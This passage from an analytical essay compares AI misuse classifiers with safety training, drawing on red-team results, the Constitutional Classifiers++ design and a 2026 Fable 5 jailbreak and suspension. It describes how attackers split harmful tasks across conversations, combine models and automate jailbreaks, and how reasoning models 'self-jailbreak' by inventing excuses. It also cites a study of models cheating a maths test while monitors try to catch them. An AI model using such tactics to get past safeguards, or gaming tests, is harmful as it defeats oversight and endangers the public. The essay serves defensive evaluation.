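The theorem proves that such a main model exists, but it doesn't show that Claude or Gemini is one. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses which once looked artificial have led to real losses, including a theft of more than $60 million from the Ethereum cryptocurrency network in 2016. That is a fair warning against promising that a filter will catch everything, but a developer can't use it to estimate how likely the failure is in a particular product.

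Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that read the answer together with the prompt. It holds even if the filter has more computing time than the main model, but it needs a different assumption, that neither can directly consult whatever determines whether an answer is harmful. Their example of a harmful answer is a business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain customers. They add that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to judge. A plainly written recipe for a known weapon is much closer to that easy case, so the theorem matters less for the chemical and biological questions that most worry developers.

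Ball and colleagues conclude from these results that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. They also argue that a filter weaker than the main model will miss things, while an equally capable one might as well replace the untrusted model. But a classifier that produces a score can't do the main model's work, and a company could afford a very capable classifier if it only had to read a small share of the traffic. The theorems show that an outside filter can fail, but not that judgment trained into the weights would succeed.

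### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

Some attacks need no disguise. Glukhov and colleagues observe that a user can ask for the parts of a harmful output in separate conversations, and each part may be acceptable on its own. The parts of a text can be as small as single letters, which no useful filter could block.

The example also shows the limit of the argument. Somebody who can assemble letters into a weapon recipe already knows the recipe, so the letters don't help them. A user benefits only if they know enough to divide the task and combine the answers but still need those answers. This should favour people with some expertise over complete beginners.

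But a second language model can supply part of that expertise. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) reports experiments that paired a weak model, which seldom refused requests, with a stronger one that solved only harmless related tasks. Together, the two models succeeded more often than either did alone.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on fifty biology questions chosen because safety-trained models refused them and weak models usually got them wrong. GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly, 18.7% with the best of four jailbreak methods, and 50.6% when the questions were split up. For models that refused less, ordinary jailbreaks often worked as well as splitting, or better. The questions were multiple choice, so some of these successes were probably lucky guesses, and picking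 the right option is much easier than carrying out a laboratory process. Still, splitting helped most against the model that was hardest to jailbreak, which suggests that any safeguard that judges one request at a time may be vulnerable to it.

Llama Guard 3, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, also did poorly. Its AUC on the separate parts was only 0.60, not much better than guessing. Training it on examples of the same attack raised this to 0.76. The test was hard because the harmless prompts were also parts of split biology questions. But a classifier can't find harm in a request that contains none, and much of the evidence of harm was in the user's other conversations.

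Brown and colleagues therefore gave a classifier each user's most suspicious prompts together, up to 30 of them. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. For the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter classifier, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The history supplied the missing context, but the smaller model couldn't make much use of it. So a company that wants to judge whole accounts probably needs a fairly capable classifier.

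This defence also requires the company to link the conversations to one person, and an attacker who knew about it could still force a high rate of false positives. Since very few users are malicious, even a defence with an AUC of 0.86 would flag many innocent people. The defence seems better suited to choosing accounts for review than to blocking them automatically.

### What the theorems leave open

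A worst-case theorem proves only that some attack exists. Most people who want dangerous help are not cryptographers, so they may not find the attack, or may take so long that the company notices first. A disguise that gets past the classifier may also make the main model's answer worse.

Repeated attempts give the company more chances too. Suppose a check catches only one harmful attempt in ten, and the company closes the account the first time. If each attempt has the same independent chance of being caught, an attacker who needs 30 attempts has a

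0.9^30 ≈ 0.04

or 4% chance of finishing on one account. This would be a terrible filter for a single request and a useful one for a long project. Attackers can open new accounts, and one who has found a reliable disguise won't face the same 10% risk each time, so the real protection would be lower. But someone searching for a disguise has to make a lot of failed attempts first.

Monitoring also avoids one of Ball and colleagues' assumptions. A filter has to be fast when a user is waiting, but a company can examine stored conversations overnight with a model as slow and capable as it likes. This review can't take back an answer the user has already received, though it may prevent the next one. Glukhov and colleagues similarly recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users, instead of hoping for a perfect classifier.

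### Reading the request and answer together

The simplest way to give a classifier more context is to have it read the request along with the answer, as an exchange classifier does. Glukhov and colleagues' result doesn't apply to exchange classifiers, because it concerns filters that see only the answer.

Cunningham and colleagues compared an exchange classifier with a pair of separate input and output classifiers while developing Constitutional Classifiers++. Human testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half as many per query. Four of the attacks on the separate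 classifiers got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. One attack on the exchange classifier did so, after 100 hours.

These results favour the exchange classifier, but two successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If successes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.032 per thousand queries, which includes the older system's rate of 0.019. The exchange classifier also used 50% more compute, because it read every answer with a larger model than the old output classifier.

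### Sending suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier

A cascade reduces the cost by running a cheap check on everything and a better one only on what the first check finds suspicious. Let c1 and c2 be the costs of the two checks as shares of the main model's cost, and let p be the share of traffic that goes on to the second. The average overhead is

c1 + p × c2

With invented values of 1% for c1, 5% for p and 25% for c2, this gives 1% + 5% × 25% = 2.25%. Running the better check on everything would take 25%.

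The formula also shows where to reduce compute next. In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the first check used about a third as much compute as the second, which read about 10% of the traffic. If the second check uses 1 unit, the average is 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units, and the first check accounts for 77% of it. The team therefore needed a first check that used much less compute, since shrinking the second would have saved little.

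In a cascade, the better classifier never sees an exchange that the first check passes, so an attacker only has to fool the weaker of the two, a weakness also noted in the earlier cost study. If the first check flags 90% of attacks and the second recognises 95% of those, the system catches 85.5%, and no improvement to the second check could take it above 90%. Because a false alarm at the first stage uses some compute but doesn't cause a refusal, the developer can lower the first threshold until the check flags nearly all known attacks, though new ones may still pass.

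Google's version uses the first check's result only when its score is clearly high or clearly low. Kramár and colleagues used an activation probe as the first check and sent the doubtful prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized language model. They report that the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone while using Flash on less than 10% of prompts, and that one such arrangement cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash. Their error measure is a weighted average that gives the most weight to wrongly blocking ordinary traffic. The error bars overlap a good deal, so the gain in accuracy is much less clear than the saving.

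### Using the main model's own activations

A probe addresses the mismatch more directly than a text classifier that uses less compute does. The main model has to interpret a disguised request to answer it, and the probe reads the activations where this happens. The probe can be very simple because the main model has already interpreted the request. Ball and colleagues' theorem also doesn't apply to probes, because it assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals.

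Probes take almost no compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier built on the 4-billion-parameter version would need about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

Training one to watch a live answer is less simple, because the label covers the whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring those sentences correctly. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the raw score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger a block, and they weighted the training penalty at each position t by

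w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

where z_t is the averaged score at that position and the sum runs over all positions s. Positions with high scores dominate the penalty. The probe can therefore score a harmless opening as harmless at little cost, but pays heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. The probe did better than the smaller of two text classifiers and nearly as well as the larger, which the team had made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining its score with the larger classifier's worked better than using either alone or combining the two text classifiers. The probe's scores were less closely correlated with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's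 were, which matters when one safeguard has to catch what another misses.

In the earlier cost study, simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. A copy of the main model with only its last layer retrained did better, slightly outperforming a classifier a quarter of the main model's size. But the test prompts came from attackers targeting different classifiers on different models, so the results don't show how well probes resist someone trying to beat them.

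Kramár and colleagues found more reason for caution. They used inputs related to cyberattacks to test probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash and three sizes of Gemini acting as text classifiers. The table shows the share of attacks each one missed.

| Classifier | Very long prompts | Prompts rewritten by an AI attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, averaged over the prompt | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Google's selected probe | 3.0% | 42.5% |
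| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 33.9% |

The simple probe failed on long prompts because averaging diluted a short harmful passage among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The selected probe instead uses the highest average over any ten tokens, which largely solved that problem. Every method in the table still had difficulty with rewritten attacks, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

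Among the language models used as classifiers, Flash was no weaker than the model it guarded, since it was also the main model in these tests. It still missed a fifth of the rewritten attacks. Pro, the more capable model, missed a third. Pro also blocked fewer harmless prompts, so it may simply have been more permissive, and neither model was specially trained for the task. Even so, a developer whose classifier matched the guarded model's ability would still have many errors to deal with.

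A probe may detect more if the main model is first asked to judge the request. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests this by adding a 29-token classification instruction after the user's text and reading the activations at the end of the instruction. The method reuses the computation already done on the prompt, and it consistently improved detection on datasets the probe wasn't trained on. Anthropic claims that a model's internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. That is plausible but not guaranteed, since Chua and colleagues found jailbreaks that lowered the harmfulness signal in the request.

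### The combined system

The final version of Constitutional Classifiers++, published in January 2026, uses all three ideas. A probe scores every exchange as the main model writes. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to an exchange classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both results, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

| System | Main model in human tests | Compute, with separate classifiers as 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
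|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The first cascade reduced compute by a factor of 5.4, and the probe reduced it by a further factor of about 8. Newer models and more efficient software contributed to the first reduction, along with the design. Anthropic puts the final overhead at roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, which largely answers the objection that good classifiers need too much compute to run on everything.

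The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scored requests but its decisions didn't affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage. The refusal rate is slightly higher than for the two previous systems, and because it is an average, it could be much higher among biologists and chemists.

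Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, with rewards of up to $35,000. To meet the team's standard for a universal jailbreak, a single attack had to get the system to answer all eight questions, and each answer had to earn at least half the marks that a model without safeguards would earn. Language models wrote the marking schemes and marked the answers. No attack met this standard. The one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, must have drawn answers to six or seven of the eight questions.

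So "no universal jailbreak" means that nobody got all eight answers under these conditions. An attack that produces six detailed answers about weapons of mass destruction is still serious. The counts alone also don't prove that the final system is more robust than the separate classifiers. If the two were equally robust and successes occurred independently, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the final system about 15% of the time. The firmer conclusion is that Anthropic made the classifiers run on far less compute, with no sign that they had become easier to beat.

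Who carries out the attacks also matters. No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the first cascade either, but expert testers outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The same could happen to the final system.

### Whether the gap grows as models improve

A more capable main model can probably understand more elaborately disguised requests and still answer them well. If the classifier stays the same, the gap between the two should grow. But developers improve their classifiers too, and Anthropic switched its classifier from Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5 during this work. Probes may also improve with the main model, since they rely on its internal representations of the text.

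*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) provides some related evidence. It studies models that exploit flaws in a mathematics test instead of solving the problems. Other models acted as monitors, reading the written reasoning and trying to catch the cheating. Larger monitors did better, although one with 72 billion parameters was not much better than one with 14 billion. Stronger cheating models were harder to catch, apparently because their reasoning was more convincing. If misuse works the same way, making the classifier larger would have diminishing returns while the main model continued to improve. But the comparison is fairly loose, because these monitors looked for deception by a model, while a safety classifier looks for harmful requests from people.

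A direct test would keep the classifier, its false positive rate and the attackers' time fixed, and change only the main model. For each main model, the researchers would measure

P(passes the classifier | the main model gives a usable harmful answer)

If this rose with each stronger model, the gap between a fixed classifier and the model it guards would be growing. Researchers could then repeat the test with the best classifier available at each date for the same share of the main model's cost, which is closer to what a company would use. A rise in that second test would be much more worrying. The results for Constitutional Classifiers++ can't show whether the gap is growing, because the classifiers changed between systems and the main model usually did too.

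Researchers could also track how much a disguise reduces the main model's ability. One jailbreak in Anthropic's tests more than halved the model's score on hard science questions. If the same disguise reduced a later model's score only from, say, 90% to 85%, it would handicap attackers much less than it does now, even if the classifier caught the same share of attempts.

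## Updating the safeguard without retraining the model

Even a well-trained classifier will miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. Many of these errors only appear after release, when far more people are using the system than tested it. Supporters of separate classifiers argue that correcting the classifier is much quicker than correcting the main model, because the classifier does one job and the developer can replace it without changing the main model's weights.

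### The two update cycles

Suppose a classifier keeps blocking the question about the warning on a bottle of bleach. If the developer trained it from written rules, as Anthropic does, the correction goes roughly like this:

1. Collect the failure and similar requests from user reports, testers or stored conversations.
2. Revise the rules, for example to allow explanations of warnings on household products.
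3. Generate new examples that fit the revised rules, and label each as allowed or prohibited.
4. Retrain the classifier.
5. Measure false positives on ordinary requests and false negatives on harmful ones, and adjust the threshold.
6. Replace the old classifier if the new one does better.

In an emergency, the developer can skip most of this process and change only the classifier's blocking threshold. This needs no training, but letting less harmful content through means blocking more harmless content, and vice versa.

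A classifier saves the most work in the fifth step. It only produces a score, so a bad update can add false positives or false negatives, but it can't make the main model worse at chemistry. The developer still has to test for both errors on many kinds of text, but has little else to check.

Correcting the main model starts much the same way. The developer collects the failure, writes examples of better responses and trains the model on them. A small amount of training might take no longer than retraining a classifier. But the same weights produce every other answer, so the developer has to re-evaluate everything the change could have affected, including refusals on other subjects, general knowledge, coding, other languages and long tasks. Side effects do happen. For example, safety training lowered Mistral-7B's exam score. The developer also has to retest the classifiers, because their thresholds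 were chosen for the old model's answers and any activation probe now receives different activations.

Claude Fable 5 gives a rough idea of how quickly classifiers and models are updated. Anthropic released it in June 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.1, in September, and changed Fable 5's classifiers at least twice in between. However, a new model includes many changes besides corrected refusals, so three months is not a fair estimate of how long one fix to the weights would take.

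### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June expecting people to find ways around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and others had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. They did find lesser jailbreaks. SC Media reported that AISI took only a few hours to develop one that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two days it also worked for tasks with several steps, though AISI never got the model to complete a long attack. AISI warned against treating these times as a measure of robustness, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

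Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

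The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. Herrera and Nolan describe a demand to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, while Axios' source at Anthropic mentions only a demand to withdraw them. The two demands differed little in practice, since nobody could responsibly retrain and test a classifier in 90 minutes. That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that required a licence for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, to use Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

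### What the bypass exposed

Anthropic says the bypass gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. In its tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had seen Amazon's report through Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people ask when defending their own systems.

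The government's reasons are harder to establish. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the Commerce Department's letter seen by Reuters, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. But The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, based on Bloomberg's copy, reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions beyond citing laws about intelligence use by an adversary's military. The two reports may be describing the same legal wording differently.

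In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, answered questions in Congress about Jassy's reported warning. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the decision, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and referred to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. He also said other departments had not reviewed the decision and were not required to.

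Others in the administration blamed Anthropic's response to the finding. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government acted only after determining that Anthropic had not done enough to resolve the problem, according to Techzine's *Amazon warned government about Anthropic models*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have imposed the controls if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Amazon's spokesperson confirmed only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't disclose those conversations.

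Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers obtained is more convincing, because it names the models Anthropic tested and anyone with the report could repeat the comparison. Kessler offered no similar detail. But Anthropic compared the models on the vulnerabilities in the report, which can't show what a more determined person could have obtained with the same technique. Officials could reasonably have worried about that even if every result in the report was harmless.

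### The June patch

While both models were offline, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that targeted the reported behaviour. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The 99% applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew about. It's a reasonable test of whether the patch worked, but it doesn't measure how the classifier would handle the variations attackers will try once that technique stops working. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out that users had already complained that the first release was too restrictive.

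The patch may have done little to limit attackers, even against the original technique. When the new classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that, in Anthropic's own tests, could find the same vulnerabilities. If those tests are right, the patch mostly changed which model finds them. That fits Anthropic's claim that the bypass was minor, but it also means that programmers had more requests wrongly blocked for a small gain in safety.

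Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the patch and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This assessment is reassuring about the system as a whole, but gives no reason to think that the patch improved it much. Outsiders can't easily check the assessment. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

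Being able to patch the classifier quickly didn't keep Fable 5 running either. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, so users went without the model for nearly three weeks. Anthropic doesn't say how much of that time it needed for the classifier, but negotiations probably took longer. Herrera and Nolan report that talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. They also cite press accounts that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass, a standard no classifier could meet through retraining.

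The settlement also covered more than the patch. On 26 June, the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so officials evidently cared about who had access as well as how good the filter was. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the letter in which Lutnick withdrew the controls. The letter lists Anthropic's promises to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Lutnick's public statement, which describes two weeks of work with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

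The episode shows that a developer can retrain a classifier for its most capable model in under three weeks without changing the model itself. To bring an update to the same negotiations, a company that relied only on safety training would have had to retrain and re-evaluate its main model, which would probably have taken longer.

### The August biology revision

Anthropic's next update loosened the biology classifier. Fable 5 had launched with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions, and Anthropic promised that day to reduce false positives as it refined the safeguards, according to CyberScoop. The company announced the revised classifier on 7 August, 59 days after the launch.

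Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally blocked harmful questions and dual-use research. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users should notice the biggest difference when they ask everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork.

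Even a quick update took weeks in this case. Retraining a small model may not take long, but people first have to decide what to allow, such as which questions about a virus a nurse should be able to ask. Safety training would require the same decisions.

Being able to revise the classifier later also let Anthropic release the model sooner. The company says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months, so it started with a very broad one and narrowed it while people used Fable 5 for other work. This is a good use of a separate classifier, provided that the unfinished version blocks too much. If it blocked too little, the public would bear the risk while the developer improved it.

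The two updates had different purposes, and Anthropic published a different half of the evidence for each.

| | June cybersecurity update | August biology update |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop a reported bypass | Stop blocking so many harmless questions |
| Published result | Blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| Missing figure | How many more harmless coding requests it blocks | What share of harmful biology requests it misses |

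Neither result means much without the missing figure. A classifier that blocked everything would stop the June technique every time, and switching off the biology classifier would remove all its fallbacks. Anthropic says the revised biology classifier better distinguishes harmless questions from dual-use ones, which is plausible after such a detailed rewrite. But raising the threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, while letting more harmful requests through. To show an improvement, Anthropic would need to publish both error rates for the old and new classifiers on the same requests.

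Anthropic later relaxed its cybersecurity rules as well. Fable 5.1's classifiers should block the same risky exchanges as before, but Anthropic now allows the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. In June, the government had taken two models off the market after one of them identified vulnerabilities. The change is consistent with Anthropic's view that much of this work is routine. But a developer can loosen a classifier as easily as tighten it, so easy updates make people safer only if the developer chooses them well.

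### Whether patching only follows attackers

Critics of patching object that developers only repair weaknesses somebody has already found, so attackers always stay one step ahead. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) offers some evidence for this. Government testers examined several versions of the company's classifiers and found weaknesses both before and after release. They also built an automated system that gradually refined a fairly weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Attackers who can automate their work may speed up their attacks as much as developers speed up their patches.

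The testers had help that ordinary attackers lack, including direct access to the classifiers' scores, so the public would probably have taken longer to find the same weaknesses. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured the safeguards to address the underlying weakness instead of just patching that attack. This should also stop related attacks nobody had tried yet.

Anthropic's main reply is that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks difficult to produce. The clearest evidence is that in the human tests of Constitutional Classifiers++, completely beating the exchange classifier took much longer than beating the separate classifiers it replaced. But only one attack managed it, and the exchange classifier was a new design rather than a patch. A patch against a single technique may delay attackers only until they find a variation. It can also make the classifier block more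 harmless requests, as happened in June, and a long series of such patches could make the system quite annoying to use.

A developer therefore has to choose which bypasses to repair urgently. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for this purpose with Amazon and other partners, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack requires, and how easily others could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. On Anthropic's account, the June bypass would presumably score 0. Assessors can raise a score when no repair will be available soon, because some jailbreaks exploit a basic ability of the model and would take a long time to fix.

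The other reply is that a quick repair gives attackers less time to use what they have found. We can estimate how much this helps with a simple model in which at most one bypass works at a time. Let F be the average number of days before somebody finds a new bypass, D the days until the developer detects it, and R the days until the developer repairs it. The share of time in which a bypass works is

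(D + R) / (F + D + R)

The table uses invented values, with F fixed at 30 days.

| | Repair takes 18 days | Repair takes 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Detection takes 2 days | 40% | 14% |
| Detection takes 40 days | 66% | 59% |

Quick repair helps a lot only when the developer learns of the bypass early, because an attacker may otherwise use it in secret for weeks. If patches also made new bypasses harder to find, raising F to 90 days, the best case would fall from 14% to about 5%. The real figures could be much worse, since several people may have different bypasses at once.

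Detection is therefore at least as important as retraining. Amazon reported its finding, but a criminal would have kept it secret. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this policy has real drawbacks with customers. It has also opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

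How much a faster fix helps also depends on the harm. A bypass that helps criminals break into computers does less damage in three days than in three weeks, because they can reach fewer victims. But somebody who obtains usable instructions for a biological weapon still has them after the patch. For that kind of harm, the classifier has to stop the first attempt that would otherwise succeed, because a quick repair only protects against later ones.

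## Keeping the safeguard apart from capability training

Developers keep training the main model on mathematics, code and other skills. This alters the weights that produce its refusals, so it can accidentally change the effects of safety training. This training doesn't affect a separate text classifier, and developers can update the classifier without changing the main model.

Isolating the classifier is most useful if ordinary training damages refusals and the classifier keeps working when the main model changes. There is good evidence for the first condition, but the second depends a lot on how the developer built the classifier.

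### How ordinary training weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, started with two models that already had safety training, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned the models on popular datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, going through each once, and then gave them 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5.

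| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its earlier training, or that training it to be more helpful may work against refusing. Mixing in safety examples helped only partly. Adding 250 to the Alpaca data cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, but with 1,000 the rate was 22.1%, still four times the original. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports similar damage in two newer models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, after training on school maths problems.

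Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found much larger changes in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They tested nine open models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, that developers had trained further on subjects such as mathematics and code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards, they did so for between 60% and 95% of the requests, without any jailbreak.

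In about 20% to 60% of these harmful answers, the written reasoning contained an excuse for answering, such as an innocent purpose that the user had never mentioned. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. To test the effect of these excuses, they had the model rewrite the sentence containing the excuse in 102 examples until the excuse was gone. The original sentences had shifted the model's activations towards complying and away from treating the request as harmful, while the replacements had almost no effect.

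The percentages from these two studies aren't comparable. Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the highest harmfulness score, while Yong and Bach counted every answer above the lowest score, including mostly unhelpful ones with one useful detail. Yong and Bach's range of 60% to 95% therefore overstates how often the models gave serious help, but the rise from under 5% on the same scale is still very large.

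Preventing the damage also takes fairly little extra training. Yong and Bach retrained one of the models, s1.1-7B, with 50 safety examples added to its 1,000 reasoning problems. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss on maths and science tests, though it still gave harmful answers to 19.7% of a separate collection of jailbreaks. A large developer would normally include much more safety training than this, but it still has to do so in every round of training and test whether it worked.

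None of this training would have changed a text classifier placed around the models. That matters most for a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, because each customer's version has different weights. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a small set of openly harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to about 90%. Restoring the refusals in each version would take a lot of work, but the company can run one classifier around all of them.

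When Yong and Bach asked the reasoning models to label the same requests, the models still called 95% to 99% of them unsafe. This is more evidence that a model can fail to refuse requests it recognises as harmful. But every request in the test was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

### One set of weights, several levels of access

Because changing a filter doesn't change the main model, a company can offer the same weights with different filters to different customers. Anthropic announced three such arrangements when it launched Fable 5.

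| Version | Cybersecurity filters | Biology and chemistry filters |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, for the public | On | On |
| Mythos 5, for cyber-defence partners | Lifted | On |
| Biology programme, for selected researchers | On | Lifted |

(Anthropic mentions lifting only the cybersecurity filters for the defence partners, so the biology filters presumably stayed on. It calls the third version Fable 5 in one place and Mythos 5 in another, an easy slip when the weights are the same.)

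The filters make a big difference in the areas they cover and very little elsewhere. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress, although nobody was trying to evade them. Anthropic says the same weights without those filters had the strongest cybersecurity skills of any model in the world. More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and users in those sessions got essentially the performance of Mythos 5.

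Sharing weights also means the company doesn't have to train and test a separate model for each group. Anthropic ran its automated tests for deception, cooperation with misuse and related behaviour on Mythos 5, and expected Fable 5 to behave similarly.

Deciding who should have access takes much longer than lifting a filter. In June, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to join the biology programme within weeks. In August, it was still promising them access, and requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company had by then set up a programme with the US government but hadn't opened enrolment. Life scientists could apply by the time Anthropic published *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which also describes a single cybersecurity programme covering four named models and future ones.

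OpenAI has used both filters and further training for its vetted users. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* announced that the company was extending its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI offered them a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to be more permissive about cybersecurity, so these users got different weights.

In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak, its wider programme for cyber defenders, into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* says the Blue tier gives access to general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards tailored to defensive work. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI calls these "system-level safeguards", which suggests an arrangement like Anthropic's. The Red tier offers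 GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model built on Sol. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, OpenAI designed GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse fewer of the riskier dual-use requests.

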